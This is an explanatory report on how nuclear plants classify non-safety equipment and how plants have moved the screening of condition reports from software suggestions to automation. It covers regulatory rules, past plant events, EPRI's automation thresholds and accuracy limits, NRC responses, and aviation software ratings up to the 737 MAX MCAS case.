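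The eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* sets out how plants must sort their equipment. A panel must include expertise in risk assessment, safety analysis, plant operation, design engineering and system engineering. It has to classify whole systems, so a plant can't select only the expensive parts whose requirements it wants to relax. The probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) needs outside peer review and must at least cover accidents that begin inside the plant at full power. The panel must also consider other hazards, such as earthquakes, even if the PRA leaves them out.

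RISC-2 is the most relevant class here because it covers equipment that is labelled non-safety but still matters to safety. But the rule is voluntary, and a plant that doesn't adopt it has no duty under it to find out which of its non-safety equipment belongs in RISC-2. Another limitation is that the classes apply to structures, systems and components, and a PRA normally represents a pump's failure as a probability. It would not usually show that the pump failed because a program had misclassified a warning about it.

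The NRC has since made a similar sorting compulsory for reactors licensed under its newer Part 53. The eCFR's *Safety categorization and special treatments* requires those plants to have a class called "Non-Safety-Related but Safety-Significant". Equipment in this class may have to meet selected parts of Appendix B where its reliability is in doubt. When deciding what treatment equipment needs, designers must also consider the human actions that the safety analysis assumes and how reliably people need to perform them. This requirement comes closer than the older rules to addressing whether a human check works.

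### When a change needs approval

A plant changes constantly after it gets its licence. Under 10 CFR 50.59, its operator can make many changes without the NRC's prior approval. Whether a change needs approval depends on the *final safety analysis report*, in which the operator describes the plant and shows that it can withstand its design basis events.

The eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* gives eight tests for whether a change needs a licence amendment. The operator needs one if the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident already analysed, or in the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction of equipment important to safety. It also needs one if the change could create a new type of accident or a malfunction with a different result, changes the design limits of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, or departs from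 the approved methods of calculation. Any change to the technical specifications in the licence needs an amendment as well.

Suppose an operator replaces mechanical pump controllers with a digital one. If the new controller could stop two pumps at once, while the old ones could fail only separately, the change may introduce a malfunction with a different result. The operator would then need approval, even if the digital controller breaks down less often. If a change passes all the tests, the operator must record why it needed no approval and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

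These tests would catch some forms of role drift. The safety analysis report describes procedures, including the actions operators are supposed to take and how quickly, so deleting such an action counts as a change. But a change must be a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function, the way staff control it, or the evaluation showing that it will work. A reviewer who gradually reads a tool's output less carefully has not made a change in this sense. Nor would anyone normally apply the eight tests to an office program that isn't in the report and has no known link to a design function.

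In June 2026, the NRC accepted a different set of tests for some newer reactors whose licences rely more heavily on PRA. According to a Federal Register notice, the older tests "may not readily apply" to these reactors. Operators must still request an exemption to use the alternative tests.

### Four events involving non-safety equipment

The most serious accident at an American nuclear power plant began early on 28 March 1979, when the main feedwater pumps stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the cooling system, then stuck open. The valve's light in the control room showed only whether an electrical signal was telling the valve to open. When the signal stopped, the light went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

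The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the relief valve was not classified as safety-related because a second valve, the block valve, could shut off a leak. The block valve was not classified as safety-related either, because the relief valve was in front of it. Each valve's classification therefore depended on the other valve working, and neither had to meet the stricter requirements.

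The emergency cooling system was safety-related, and it started automatically. But the reactor's cooling system appeared too full on the instruments, so the operators cut the flow of emergency water. They could also see that the pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, but they were used to high readings because one of the valves had been leaking before the accident. Coolant escaped for more than two hours before someone closed the block valve. About half the core melted, although the containment building held in most of the radioactive material.

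In response, the NRC required control rooms to show the actual position of relief valves and to have a display that gathers the plant's most important safety readings in one place. The investigations also led it to use risk assessment more widely. Until then, according to its explanation of 50.69, it had used such methods only in specialised areas.

On 25 January 2003, one of those displays, classified as non-safety, stopped working at Davis-Besse in Ohio. The Slammer worm had entered the company's business network through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall, then spread to the plant's network. It infected a server that lacked a patch Microsoft had released six months earlier. The worm's traffic disabled the safety display for almost five hours and another plant computer for about six, according to a notice the NRC sent to other plants that August.

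No safety system had to act, because the reactor had been shut down for almost a year. The control room also had analogue instruments that did not depend on the network, and they kept working. They were an independent check on the display, and operators could have used them even if the reactor had been running. The event would have been far more serious at a plant that had removed its analogue instruments because the computer display was convenient.

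Excessive network traffic led to a shutdown at Browns Ferry 3 in Alabama on 19 August 2006. Both of the pumps that recirculate water through the core stopped, and the operators successfully shut the reactor down by hand. The devices that controlled the pumps' speed were non-safety and shared a network with other plant equipment. They had stopped responding because of the traffic. A controller in the water-purification system failed at about the same time, but the company running the plant could not establish whether the controller had flooded the network or had been overwhelmed by the same traffic. The company installed firewalls to limit the traffic that could reach the devices.

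On 7 March 2008, an engineer installed a software update on a business-network computer at Hatch Unit 2, a nuclear reactor in Georgia. The computer collected chemical and diagnostic data from a plant control system, and the software was designed to keep the data on both machines the same. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system too. According to accounts of the operator's report to the NRC, safety systems registered the missing data as a drop in cooling water and tripped the reactor. The reactor stayed shut down for about two days. The operator said the emergency systems had worked as designed.

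The business computer was non-safety, and people did not even think of it as part of the plant. The Maintenance Rule, read literally, covers any plant equipment whose failure could trip the reactor, but a plant can list only the connections that somebody has found. The engineer did not know that restarting one machine would reset the other. Anyone applying the tests in 50.59 with only that engineer's knowledge would have had no reason to seek approval.

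None of the three computer events led to a rule of its own. In March 2009 the NRC issued 10 CFR 73.54, which requires plants to protect computers and networks from cyberattack. Regardless of how a support system is classified, the rule covers it if compromising it could harm safety, security or emergency response. In 2010 the Commission decided that the rule also covers some equipment on the electricity-generating side of the plant.

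That rule grew out of security orders issued after the attacks of September 2001, and it addresses deliberate attacks. Only the Davis-Besse incident involved malicious software. Some defences also work against mistakes. For example, a link that lets data leave the control network but not enter it would have blocked both the worm at Davis-Besse and the reset at Hatch. It would not have helped at Browns Ferry if the traffic came from inside the plant's own network.

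Four events can't show how often non-safety faults are dangerous. Many reactor trips begin with equipment on the generating side, and safety systems exist partly to deal with them. At Browns Ferry and Hatch, those systems worked as intended during the shutdown. Three Mile Island was different because non-safety equipment also gave false information to operators who could override a safety system. A false reading can therefore do more harm than a broken pump, because it can lead operators to switch off safety systems that are working.

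### Safety-related equipment that matters little

The operator of the South Texas Project nuclear plant provided much of the evidence that the safety-related label is also too broad. In 1996 it asked to relax quality assurance for the many safety-related components that it had rated as unimportant in its risk assessment. The NRC agreed in November 1997, but the savings were disappointing because replacement parts for these components still had to meet separate rules on earthquakes, harsh conditions and pressure equipment. The operator asked for a wider exemption in 1999 and got it in 2001. The NRC based 50.69 largely on this experience.

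Supporters of relaxing the rules argue that it saves money and lets engineers spend less time on paperwork for an unimportant drain valve and more on a pump that matters. Industry representatives also cited a study suggesting that ordinary commercial parts fail about as often as safety-related ones, but the NRC declined to rely on it because nobody had submitted it for formal review.

State officials and public interest groups thought the proposed rule too weak to ensure that RISC-3 equipment would work in an accident. Some of the industry's own comments supported their concern. Several companies believed that occasionally running a pump or moving a valve was enough to show it was ready. The NRC replied that experience had shown otherwise, since a valve that moves freely in a routine test may not close against the flow in an accident. Another commenter thought the rule would excuse electrical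 equipment from any consideration of ageing. The NRC rejected this reading, but it removed some of the more detailed requirements from the final rule and left plants freer to choose their own methods.

Equipment that has little effect on safety individually can have a large effect if many pieces fail together. If a plant buys cheaper valves for 200 minor uses and they all share a defect, an earthquake could disable many of them at once. After commenters raised this problem, the NRC added a requirement that plants find the cause of significant faults in RISC-3 equipment and prevent them from recurring. Plants must also show that relaxing the rules would increase the frequency of core damage by only a small amount, if at all.

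How much equipment a plant classifies as unimportant depends on the method it uses. *Safety Evaluation for a Topical Report* (Biro, Circle and colleagues, 2025) reviews how plants classify pipes and other parts that hold pressure. In trials, an early method put almost all of these parts in the high-significance group. Plants adopting 50.69 have since used a less strict method, and the newer one under review relaxes the criteria further.

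The established methods avoid using a low risk to justify dropping the precautions that keep it low, a mistake that any classification based on risk could make. The risk from a pipe burst is the frequency of bursts multiplied by the probability that a burst leads to core damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe bursts once in 10,000 years and one burst in 1,000 damages the core. The pipe then causes core damage once in 10 million years, which sounds negligible. But the pipe may burst so rarely because the plant inspects it. If the plant stops inspecting it because the risk is low, and bursts become ten times as common, the risk also rises tenfold.

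These methods therefore assume the pipe has burst and classify the pipe by p alone, which doesn't depend on whether anyone inspects it. The same reasoning applies to an advisory tool rated harmless because staff catch its errors. If staff check less, the rating no longer holds.

A risk assessment can also go out of date as the plant changes. Under 50.69, plants must review their classifications at least once every two refuelling outages. But the NRC acknowledges in its 2026 inspection procedure that, after approving a plant's use of risk assessment, it had no follow-up inspection to confirm that the risk model still matched the plant. NRC staff visited eight facilities to work out what inspectors should look for. Inspectors can now ask, for example, whether engineers who modify equipment must formally notify the people who maintain the model, or just tell them informally.

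The NRC wants to rely more on risk assessment. In September 2026 it proposed a broad revision of its reactor rules under an executive order on modernising nuclear regulation. The revision would match earthquake requirements more closely to risk, reduce routine reporting and change the rules for reporting non-emergency events (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The revision was not yet in force in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a narrower rule on test data as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. The details of the reporting changes could affect how much regulators learn about non-safety equipment. For example, the shutdown at Hatch was not an emergency, but other plants could learn from it because the operator had to report it.

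## How did screening of nuclear condition reports move from advice to automation?

At some American nuclear plants, software first suggested a severity rating for each condition report, and a committee still read every report. Some plants then let the software rate some of the reports on its own. At one utility, this change took between one and two years. The software was classified as non-safety throughout.

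### From a report to a repair

Any employee who notices a problem at a nuclear plant can write a condition report. A typical American plant collects 10,000 or more a year, on anything from a cracked sidewalk to a potentially unsafe operating condition, according to *CAP Intelligent Advisor* (2023) from NEI, the industry's trade association. Each plant has a corrective action program to sort these reports and get the important problems fixed.

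The steps vary between plants, but usually the author's manager first checks that the report is accurate. A screening committee of experienced staff then decides whether it describes a *condition adverse to quality*, which roughly means a defect or a departure from requirements that could affect safety. The few worst cases are called *significant* conditions adverse to quality. The committee also decides how much effort to spend on finding the cause, assigns the problem to a group and lists what that group must do. More senior managers often review the results.

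Screening takes a lot of time. At one plant, five or six people met four times a week to screen reports, with input from another 20 to 30. Screening 9,000 reports a year cost about $1 million, or $112 each, according to *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), a guide from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that does research for power companies.

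If something needs repair, staff turn the condition report into a work order. They give the order a priority, decide whether the repair can go ahead while the reactor is running, and check whether the work would affect backup equipment or disturb the plant. Planners then write the instructions, schedulers find a week for the job, and a crew does it. Al Rashdan, Giraud and colleagues (2024) traced this process for Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, in *Scalable Methods to Automate Manual Work Management Activities Using Artificial Intelligence*.

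Suppose someone reports that a backup cooling pump leaks a little oil when it starts. If the committee rates the report as adverse, an engineer works out whether the pump could run for hours in an accident. If the committee rates it as trivial, nobody checks this, and the repair may wait for months. The pump still has its safety-related label and requirements, but it may not work in an accident.

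A low rating can also prevent later checks. EPRI notes that plants need to check only the more severe condition reports for events that the NRC must be told about, though some plants check them all. A single rating that is too low could therefore delay the repair, cancel the investigation and keep the NRC from learning of the problem.

### From suggestions to decisions

Nuclearn, which sells screening software, wrote EPRI's guide under contract. The guide advises plants to consider hiring an experienced contractor or vendor, which is a reason to discount its enthusiasm somewhat. But it explains frankly how these systems can fail, and it describes the experience of five utilities, identified only by letters.

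The guide recommends automating in stages. A plant first agrees on which decisions to automate and which past reports to train the software on. In the *assess* stage, developers test the software on old reports, where mistakes do no harm. In the *recommend* stage, it fills in suggestions on new reports, but the committee still decides every case. In *semi-automation*, reports that meet certain conditions, such as a high confidence score, skip the committee. In full *automation*, the software handles as many reports as it can, and people screen the uncertain cases and a sample of the rest.

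In the recommend stage, the plant can estimate the software's accuracy by counting how often reviewers change its suggestions, but this count misses the errors that reviewers don't notice. If the software is wrong on 5% of reports and reviewers, who see its answer already filled in, correct 40% of those errors, the plant will record an error rate of 2%. Automation bias therefore makes the software look more accurate than it is, which becomes a reason to remove the reviewers.

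Utility G, which handles about 20,000 reports a year, set up a data science team in 2017. It started with software that suggested trend codes, the labels that help staff spot recurring problems. At first staff had to copy the suggestions by hand from a separate web page, which took up much of the time the software saved. Some staff ignored it. By mid-2019 the utility had automated trend coding completely.

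For screening, Utility G had the software fill in the form before the committee saw it. EPRI gives two accounts of what followed. In one, the software made recommendations for about a year before roughly 10% of reports began to bypass the committee. In the other, it made recommendations from autumn 2019 to summer 2021, after which screening was fully automated for about 20% of reports. The higher share may be a later figure, but the accounts also differ on how long the software only made recommendations. At 20,000 reports a year, these shares mean that 2,000 to 4,000 skip the committee.

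Those reports go straight to management review with the software's ratings filled in. Reviewers can still catch an error, but they start from those ratings instead of making a fresh judgement. EPRI reports that the automated severity ratings were 100% accurate and that the program's owners wanted to automate more. It does not explain who checked the ratings or how.

Utility D removed more of its human review, though its tool was less accurate. In August 2020 it began using a version of IBM's Watson that it had first trained on 750 old reports. After further training, the tool was right 96.9% of the time about whether a condition was adverse and 83.1% of the time about its severity. At 9,000 reports a year, that is about 280 errors about whether a condition is adverse and 1,500 about severity, which remain in the records unless someone corrects them.

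Utility D's tool officially still only made recommendations, but the plant used it to eliminate the committee's meeting and two rounds of pre-screening. Reviewers began to "grade by exception", which presumably means looking closely only at results that seem wrong. EPRI estimates the new cost of screening at about $13 per report. The yearly fee for Watson alone is about $14 per report, so the estimate doesn't seem to include any pay for people to read the reports.

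Plants move beyond advice because they save money only when people stop reading some of the reports. In the recommend stage, staff do almost the same work as before, plus a few extra steps, so a tool that stayed advisory would be hard to justify on cost. Poor results can still prevent automation. Utility E's 2020 pilot ended with an accuracy of about 79%, and the utility decided that this was not enough to automate anything.

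### A formula for skipping the committee

EPRI's guide includes a formula for how confident the software should be before a report skips the committee. Let V be the value of automating one report correctly, C the cost of automating one wrongly, and p the probability that the software is right. Automation pays when p × V is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means that p must be greater than

C / (C + V).

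The guide assumes that a wrong automated decision costs $2,400 (C) and a correct one saves $100 (V), so the threshold is 2,400 / (2,400 + 100), or 96%. If a plant automates 100 reports that each have a 96% chance of being right, then on average the 96 correct ones save $9,600 and the four wrong ones cost $9,600. At 95%, the plant would save $9,500 and lose $12,000. The threshold applies to the least certain report that the plant automates, so the average accuracy would be higher.

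The algebra is correct, but the resulting threshold depends on what a plant includes in C. EPRI lists repeated events and equipment failure among the possible costs, but says that plants usually count only the direct costs, mainly those of reclassifying the report later and of spending the wrong amount of effort on it. The justification is that a plant should tune its software well enough to avoid the extreme costs. But plants tune the software partly with this formula, so leaving out those costs makes the threshold too low to prevent them.

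As an invented example, suppose one wrong automation in 1,000 hides a problem that eventually costs $10 million. That adds an average of $10,000 to the cost of each error, so C becomes $12,400 and the threshold rises to 99.2%. The plant should then accept fewer than one error in 100 among its least certain automated reports, instead of four. A plant could hardly learn the true figure from experience, because at 40 wrong automations a year it would hit the $10 million problem about once in 25 years.

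The formula can also be too strict, because people make mistakes as well. EPRI recommends including the expected cost of human errors in V. If the committee gets 3% of reports wrong and its errors cost as much as the software's, the thresholds fall considerably.

| Assumptions | C | V | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI's example | $2,400 | $100 | 96.0% |
| One error in 1,000 costs an extra $10 million | $12,400 | $100 | 99.2% |
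| EPRI's example, with 3% human error | $2,400 | $172 | 93.3% |
| Extra $10 million cost and 3% human error | $12,400 | $472 | 96.3% |

The last row is close to EPRI's original answer, but only because it rests on the assumption that human errors are as dangerous as the software's. A committee may mostly disagree about borderline cases and rarely overlook a failing pump, while software may make fewer mistakes overall but miss a serious report because it is worded unusually. The reverse is also possible, since a tired committee might skim reports late in the day. A plant would have to compare which reports the committee and the software get wrong, as well as how many.

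The software's confidence scores are another weak point. EPRI warns that they are almost always somewhat inaccurate, and that training a model for maximum accuracy can push its scores towards 0% or 100%. If the software were right about only 90% of the reports it scored at 96%, automating 100 of them would save $9,000 but cost $24,000. The guide therefore advises plants to start with very high thresholds and lower them gradually.

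The chance that a report contains an error also grows with the number of fields the software fills in. If each field is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, 86% of reports with three automated fields will contain no errors. With ten fields, about 60% will be free of errors. To keep 95% of ten-field reports free of errors, the software would need to be 99.5% accurate on each field.

Many of these errors are minor. If the software sends a job to the wrong maintenance team, the team can pass it on. But errors in related fields may occur together. Software that rates a report too low is also likely to assign it too little effort. When errors occur together, fewer reports contain them, but the fields in a bad report will look consistent, so the reader will have no mismatch to notice.

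### Why serious reports are hard to learn

Among about 839,000 condition reports from five utilities, Al Rashdan and colleagues found only 112 that plants had labelled as significant, or one in 7,500. Software that flagged none of the reports would therefore be 99.99% accurate, despite missing every significant one.

The researchers tried several ways to find these reports and apparently set them all to catch about 30%. The best method found 34 of the 112 and raised 36 false alarms. It could have found more but would also have raised more false alarms. When the researchers used data from a single utility, which had only six significant reports, the same kind of method found two and raised 578 false alarms. A utility that trains software only on its own records may therefore have far too few examples.

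Researchers also tested the more common decision, whether a condition is adverse at all, on about 879,000 reports. The best method, which weighted words by how often they appeared, was right 93% of the time but marked 28,048 of roughly 162,000 adverse reports (17%) as not adverse. The method had to rate every report, so a plant that automated only the highest-confidence ratings would miss a smaller share.

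In that test, methods that used language models did worse than the simple word weights. Today's models understand text much better, but they would still have to learn from the plants' own inconsistent ratings, and understanding a report better doesn't establish which of two conflicting ratings is right. The researchers found that practices differ between utilities and that even one utility's ratings can change over time.

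The laboratory's screening tool is MIRACLE (Machine Intelligence for Review and Analysis of Condition Logs and Entries). Its developers received data from 39 American reactors, and one utility uses it as part of its screening system. Al Rashdan said in Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* that in tests "the machine outperformed the human every time", but the article gives no figures.

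Such a claim is hard to prove when human ratings are also used as the correct answers. Giraud (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Work Management and Inspection Automation*, compared human and machine ratings of 1,945 reports. People rated 677 reports as adverse. The machine rated 199 of those as not adverse and rated 23 others as adverse. If the human ratings were correct, the machine missed 29% of the adverse reports, but people may instead have been far too cautious. Experts would have to reread the 222 disputed reports to find out.

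A plant could have software rate reports separately from its committee and send any disagreement to another person. The software would then add a check to the committee's review instead of replacing it. But the plant would still pay the committee to read every report, so it would give up most of the savings from automation.

The most dangerous report may be unlike any in the software's training data. EPRI warns that most algorithms can't detect such reports and may give them a wrong rating with high confidence. It suggests adding a separate program to detect unusual reports and send them to people. It also expects plants to keep screening the most critical reports by hand, but manual screening helps only if a person or program identifies a report as critical before it skips the committee.

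Automation also reduces the supply of new training examples, because the software learns from the committee's ratings and the committee no longer rates every report. Training the next version on the software's own ratings would make it more confident in its existing mistakes, so EPRI advises developers to exclude automatically rated reports from the training data.

This matters because a plant may rename a department, buy new equipment or decide to treat a certain kind of injury more seriously. Managers can explain such a change to a committee in one meeting, but software may need new examples and retraining. EPRI's solution is to keep sending people some of the reports that the software could handle. These people provide new examples and a check on the software's accuracy.

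### The case for automation

EPRI estimates from experience, without a formal study, that manual screening is 95% to 99% accurate on most decisions. It puts the error rate at 1% to 2% for the most important fields and at 25% or more for trend codes. Different people can rate the same report differently, and NEI likewise notes that reviews vary with the reviewers' experience. A committee that screens 10,000 reports a year and is right 98% of the time would still get 200 wrong, so a plant that rejects software because it might make a single mistake is holding it to a standard that its own staff can't meet.

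Automation may also leave more time for serious problems. If software handled 20% of reports and the committee worked the same hours, each remaining report would get 25% more time. EPRI writes that some plants will choose to spend the saved time on their most important reports instead of reducing total hours. This is a strong argument for automation, but only if managers don't cut the committee's hours. Utility D, however, aimed to cut the cost of screening by 85%.

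Plants can also limit the damage from errors. EPRI recommends that people eventually recheck 5% to 10% of the reports that the software would otherwise handle alone, without knowing which ones are part of the test. This could give a fair estimate of the software's accuracy, provided that the reviewers don't see its answer first. EPRI also recommends an emergency stop that sends all reports back to people.

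Rules can keep certain reports away from the software, such as those that mention safety culture or come from auditors. EPRI is generally critical of keyword rules because they match words without regard to context. For example, a rule that flags the name of an emergency cooling system will also flag a report that an operator was late for a class about it. Here, though, a false alarm only means that a person reads a trivial report. The rules help less when a serious report contains none of the expected words.

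Sampling has limits too. If a plant automates the screening of 4,000 reports a year and reviewers find no errors in a 5% sample of 200, there could still be as many as about 60 errors among the 4,000, at 95% confidence. Most of those would probably be harmless, but the sample can't rule out a few serious ones. Several years of samples without errors would be much more convincing, as long as neither the software nor the plant changed.

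In 2022, few plants seem to have had such safeguards. EPRI found no specific quality control methods in any of the projects it surveyed. It also states that none of them monitored their software, although it describes monitoring at Utility A, which had automated part of its Maintenance Rule work. The lack of safeguards was less dangerous then because people in most projects still reviewed almost all of the output, but it would matter more as plants automated a larger share of the work.

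The guide is inconsistent about monitoring. It calls monitoring critical, but also suggests omitting it to save money, with high thresholds or an automatic return to manual screening to limit the risk. Omitting it would save little, since the guide estimates that one system for checking whether the software still works costs about $8,500 a year, compared with $520,000 to set up automated screening.

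### Beyond screening

Screening accounts for only a small part of what plants could save by using AI. Al Rashdan and colleagues estimate that using AI throughout the process, from screening to the records that follow a repair, could save about $14 million per reactor each year. Screening would contribute $0.9 million of this, and planning, which now costs $7.8 million, would contribute $7.7 million. These figures are upper limits because the researchers counted most partly automated steps as fully automated. They also warn that some of the most valuable functions, such as reviewing and writing documents, were not ready for use in 2024.

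Automating those later steps would also remove people who might notice a bad rating, such as a planner who reads that a backup pump leaks oil and realises that the job shouldn't wait. The safety of automating one step therefore depends partly on who still reads the report in the next, even though the savings from each step look separate.

Nuclearn also wants to automate decisions about what the NRC must approve or be told about. Its chief executive, Bradley Fox, presented these plans in *Automating 50.59s with AI (and some other Engineering tasks too)* at an NRC workshop in September 2025. Fox, who was also one of two lead authors on EPRI's guide, said more than 65 reactors worldwide were using Nuclearn's software.

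Rule 50.59 determines which changes need the NRC's approval. Engineers first decide whether the rule applies to a change, then screen the change and, if necessary, carry out a full evaluation. Fox's slides suggest that for every 100 decisions about whether the rule applies, there are about ten screenings and one evaluation. He considers software for the first two steps "deployable today", but thinks it is hard to make AI as rigorous as human engineers in full evaluations.

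The easier and more frequent steps, which are the sensible ones to automate first, also determine which changes get a full evaluation. If the software wrongly classifies a change as needing no further analysis, the engineers best able to spot the problem may never see the change. Its accuracy on routine changes would reveal little about this risk, for the same reason that overall accuracy reveals little about serious condition reports.

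Fox showed that asking a chatbot to screen reports was not good enough. When Nuclearn asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to screen a missed valve test, the model listed four screening questions, although the industry's guidance has only two. Newer models may avoid that mistake. Nuclearn's system breaks the first decision into more than 20 steps and makes over 80 requests to language models.

Nuclearn's system also copies the checks that human engineers use. For example, a separate AI agent challenges the analysis. This agent may catch careless mistakes, but it is not necessarily an independent check, because two agents that use the same model and search the same documents can share a misunderstanding. A human engineer would be more independent if they started from the proposed change rather than the system's report.

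Plans to automate reportability decisions, which determine what a plant must tell the NRC after an event, have also become more ambitious. In 2022 EPRI thought software was unlikely to handle the whole review, but expected it could decide which reports needed one. By 2025 Fox's plans included software that would determine whether an event was reportable and complete the form, as well as help staff make their own decisions. A wrong decision not to report is especially hard to discover, because the NRC can't easily question a decision about an event it has never heard of.

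The industry is also building a shared assistant. Austin (2026), in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, described it to an NRC symposium in March 2026. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that promotes safety, sponsors the project, EPRI manages it, and the company Atomic Canyon develops the software. The plan was to deploy the full system in the second or third quarter of 2026.

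NIVA's initial uses are explaining technical topics to staff, searching records of past problems across the industry, and helping to write troubleshooting plans for malfunctioning equipment. The troubleshooting plans affect the reactor most directly, because a bad plan could lead staff to look for the wrong fault. Austin's slides label all the sample answers as unverified.

A shared assistant could spread useful lessons quickly, for example by showing an engineer within minutes how another plant fixed the same type of pump. But if its search regularly overlooks a certain kind of failure, staff at many plants could wrongly conclude that nobody has seen it before. With separate systems, engineers at one plant might still find a failure that another plant's search had missed.

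### What the regulator has done

When the first screening systems came into use between 2017 and 2019, there was "minimal regulatory scrutiny", according to EPRI, though this is the vendor's description, not the NRC's. The NRC began holding public workshops on AI in 2021. The agendas in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* show that the utility Exelon spoke that August about automating its corrective action program and gave an update in November, when Nuclearn's founders also spoke. The NRC has therefore known about automated screening since at least 2021.

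In 2022 EPRI expected the NRC to focus more on AI that directly affects a plant's operation than on administrative work such as screening. Craig Primer of Idaho National Laboratory made a similar distinction when he told Reuters Events that AI would not be used for safety-related functions. His statement is reassuring about software that would shut down a reactor, but it does not cover software that decides how soon someone repairs a safety-related pump.

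In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a joint paper on principles for using AI safely and securely in nuclear facilities. A month later the NRC published a review of its regulations and more than 500 guides, which found the existing framework "generally sufficient" for AI but identified areas that might need more guidance.

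*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports possible gaps in 71 guides and sorts them into eight categories. One category, "implied manual actions", presumably covers guidance that assumes, without saying so, that a person will do something. Automated screening raises this problem because a procedure may require a plant to review a report without specifying that a person must read it. Another category covers regular testing and monitoring.

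An NRC working group then considered nine ways to respond. In September 2025 it ranked writing new regulations among the least desirable options, along with changing nothing and relying on industry standards. It preferred various kinds of guidance and recommended that each technical area choose what suited it, starting with topics such as equipment monitoring and cybersecurity. This approach is flexible and faster than making new rules. But screening could be overlooked, since it affects every technical area and none is clearly responsible for it.

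The group also acknowledged that, without guidance, applicants and NRC reviewers find it hard to judge whether an application is complete. A plant that automates its screening would normally not submit an application, because the software is classified as non-safety. Guidance for applicants would therefore not affect that plant unless inspectors also used it.

The NRC's overview of its work on AI, last reviewed on 5 November 2026, mentions no guidance specific to screening. (The page now mostly uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI".) But the NRC can find a badly run program without a special rule, because its inspections already cover how well plants report, screen and resolve problems. An inspector could sample reports that the software has screened, ask experienced staff to rate them without seeing the software's answers, and compare the results.

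The NRC is also exploring similar technology for its own work. It is developing a framework with the French regulator and a German safety research organisation for using language processing in nuclear oversight. The American part would classify the written descriptions in event reports, with experts still making the judgements. This could help the agency notice patterns across many plants, but it would not reveal a problem that a plant's own software had wrongly rated as too minor to report.

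## How does aviation classify software, and where has that gone wrong?

Engineers classify the software on an airliner by how bad the consequences would be if it failed. Those consequences depend partly on what the pilots do, so most ratings rely on an assumption about how pilots will respond. On the Boeing 737 MAX, pilots did not respond to a fault as Boeing had assumed, and two crashes killed 346 people. Other software never goes through this process, including the laptop programs pilots use to calculate take-off speeds.

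### From a failure to a software level

The process starts with a *functional hazard assessment*. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, such as displaying airspeed, and ask what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. They put each bad outcome, or *failure condition*, into one of five severity categories. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives a maximum average rate for each category except the mildest, with lower maximums for more severe outcomes.

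The category also determines how carefully the manufacturer must develop the software. Engineers can measure how quickly a valve wears out, but a programming mistake is there from the start, so a failure rate for software means little. The industry standard DO-178C instead sets five levels of rigour, from E to A. *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes how each category of failure condition determines the level.

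| Failure condition | Effect on the crew | Highest rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | 0 |
| Minor | Slightly more work | About 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| Major | Significantly more work | About 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Hazardous | Too much work to rely on them | About 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Catastrophic | Death or incapacity | About 1 in a billion | A | 71 |

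Level C tests must run every statement in the code. Level B tests must also make every decision come out both true and false, and level A tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself. These tests all check the code against its requirements, so even level A software will reliably perform a dangerous function if the requirements include one.

The category also affects the rest of the design. Engineers must ensure that no single failure, however rare, can cause a catastrophic condition. They must analyse hazardous and catastrophic conditions in detail, but for a major condition they can often just point to a similar system with a good record. If they choose too mild a category at the start, they may therefore skip the analysis that would have exposed the mistake.

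Engineers may consider the crew's ability to notice and handle a failure. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew mistake. If the signs of a failure are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, engineers can assume that the crew will act correctly. This amounts to setting c in the earlier formula, the share of errors that people catch, to 100%.

Even a small rate of crew error can matter. Suppose a fault will destroy the aircraft unless the crew corrects it. If the fault occurs once in 10 million flight hours, the crew must correct it 99 times out of 100 to keep crashes to one in a billion hours. If engineers rate the fault as major and let it occur once in 100,000 hours, the crew must correct it 9,999 times out of 10,000.

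The system as a whole has worked well. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. After the MAX crashes, the FAA commissioned this review from its own experts and others at NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

### How MCAS outgrew its rating

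The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up when the wings meet the air at a steep angle. Boeing added a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to the flight control software to counter this. MCAS tilts the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and let it move the stabiliser by at most 0.6° at a time. Flight tests showed that the aircraft's handling also needed correcting near a stall at low speed, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5°. The stabiliser could move only 4.2° in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations could move it all 4.2°, instead of the seven needed under the original limit.

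Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major" in normal flight, and kept that rating after the change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing expected pilots to respond correctly within four seconds, taking one second to recognise the problem and three to react. At 0.27° a second, MCAS would move the stabiliser just over 1° in that time, which Boeing thought pilots could easily overcome.

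The higher limit made that assumption far more important. MCAS would have stopped by itself after about two seconds under the original limit, before the pilots were expected to respond, but it could run for about nine seconds under the new one. A slow response, which would have made almost no difference before, would now more than double how far the stabiliser moved.

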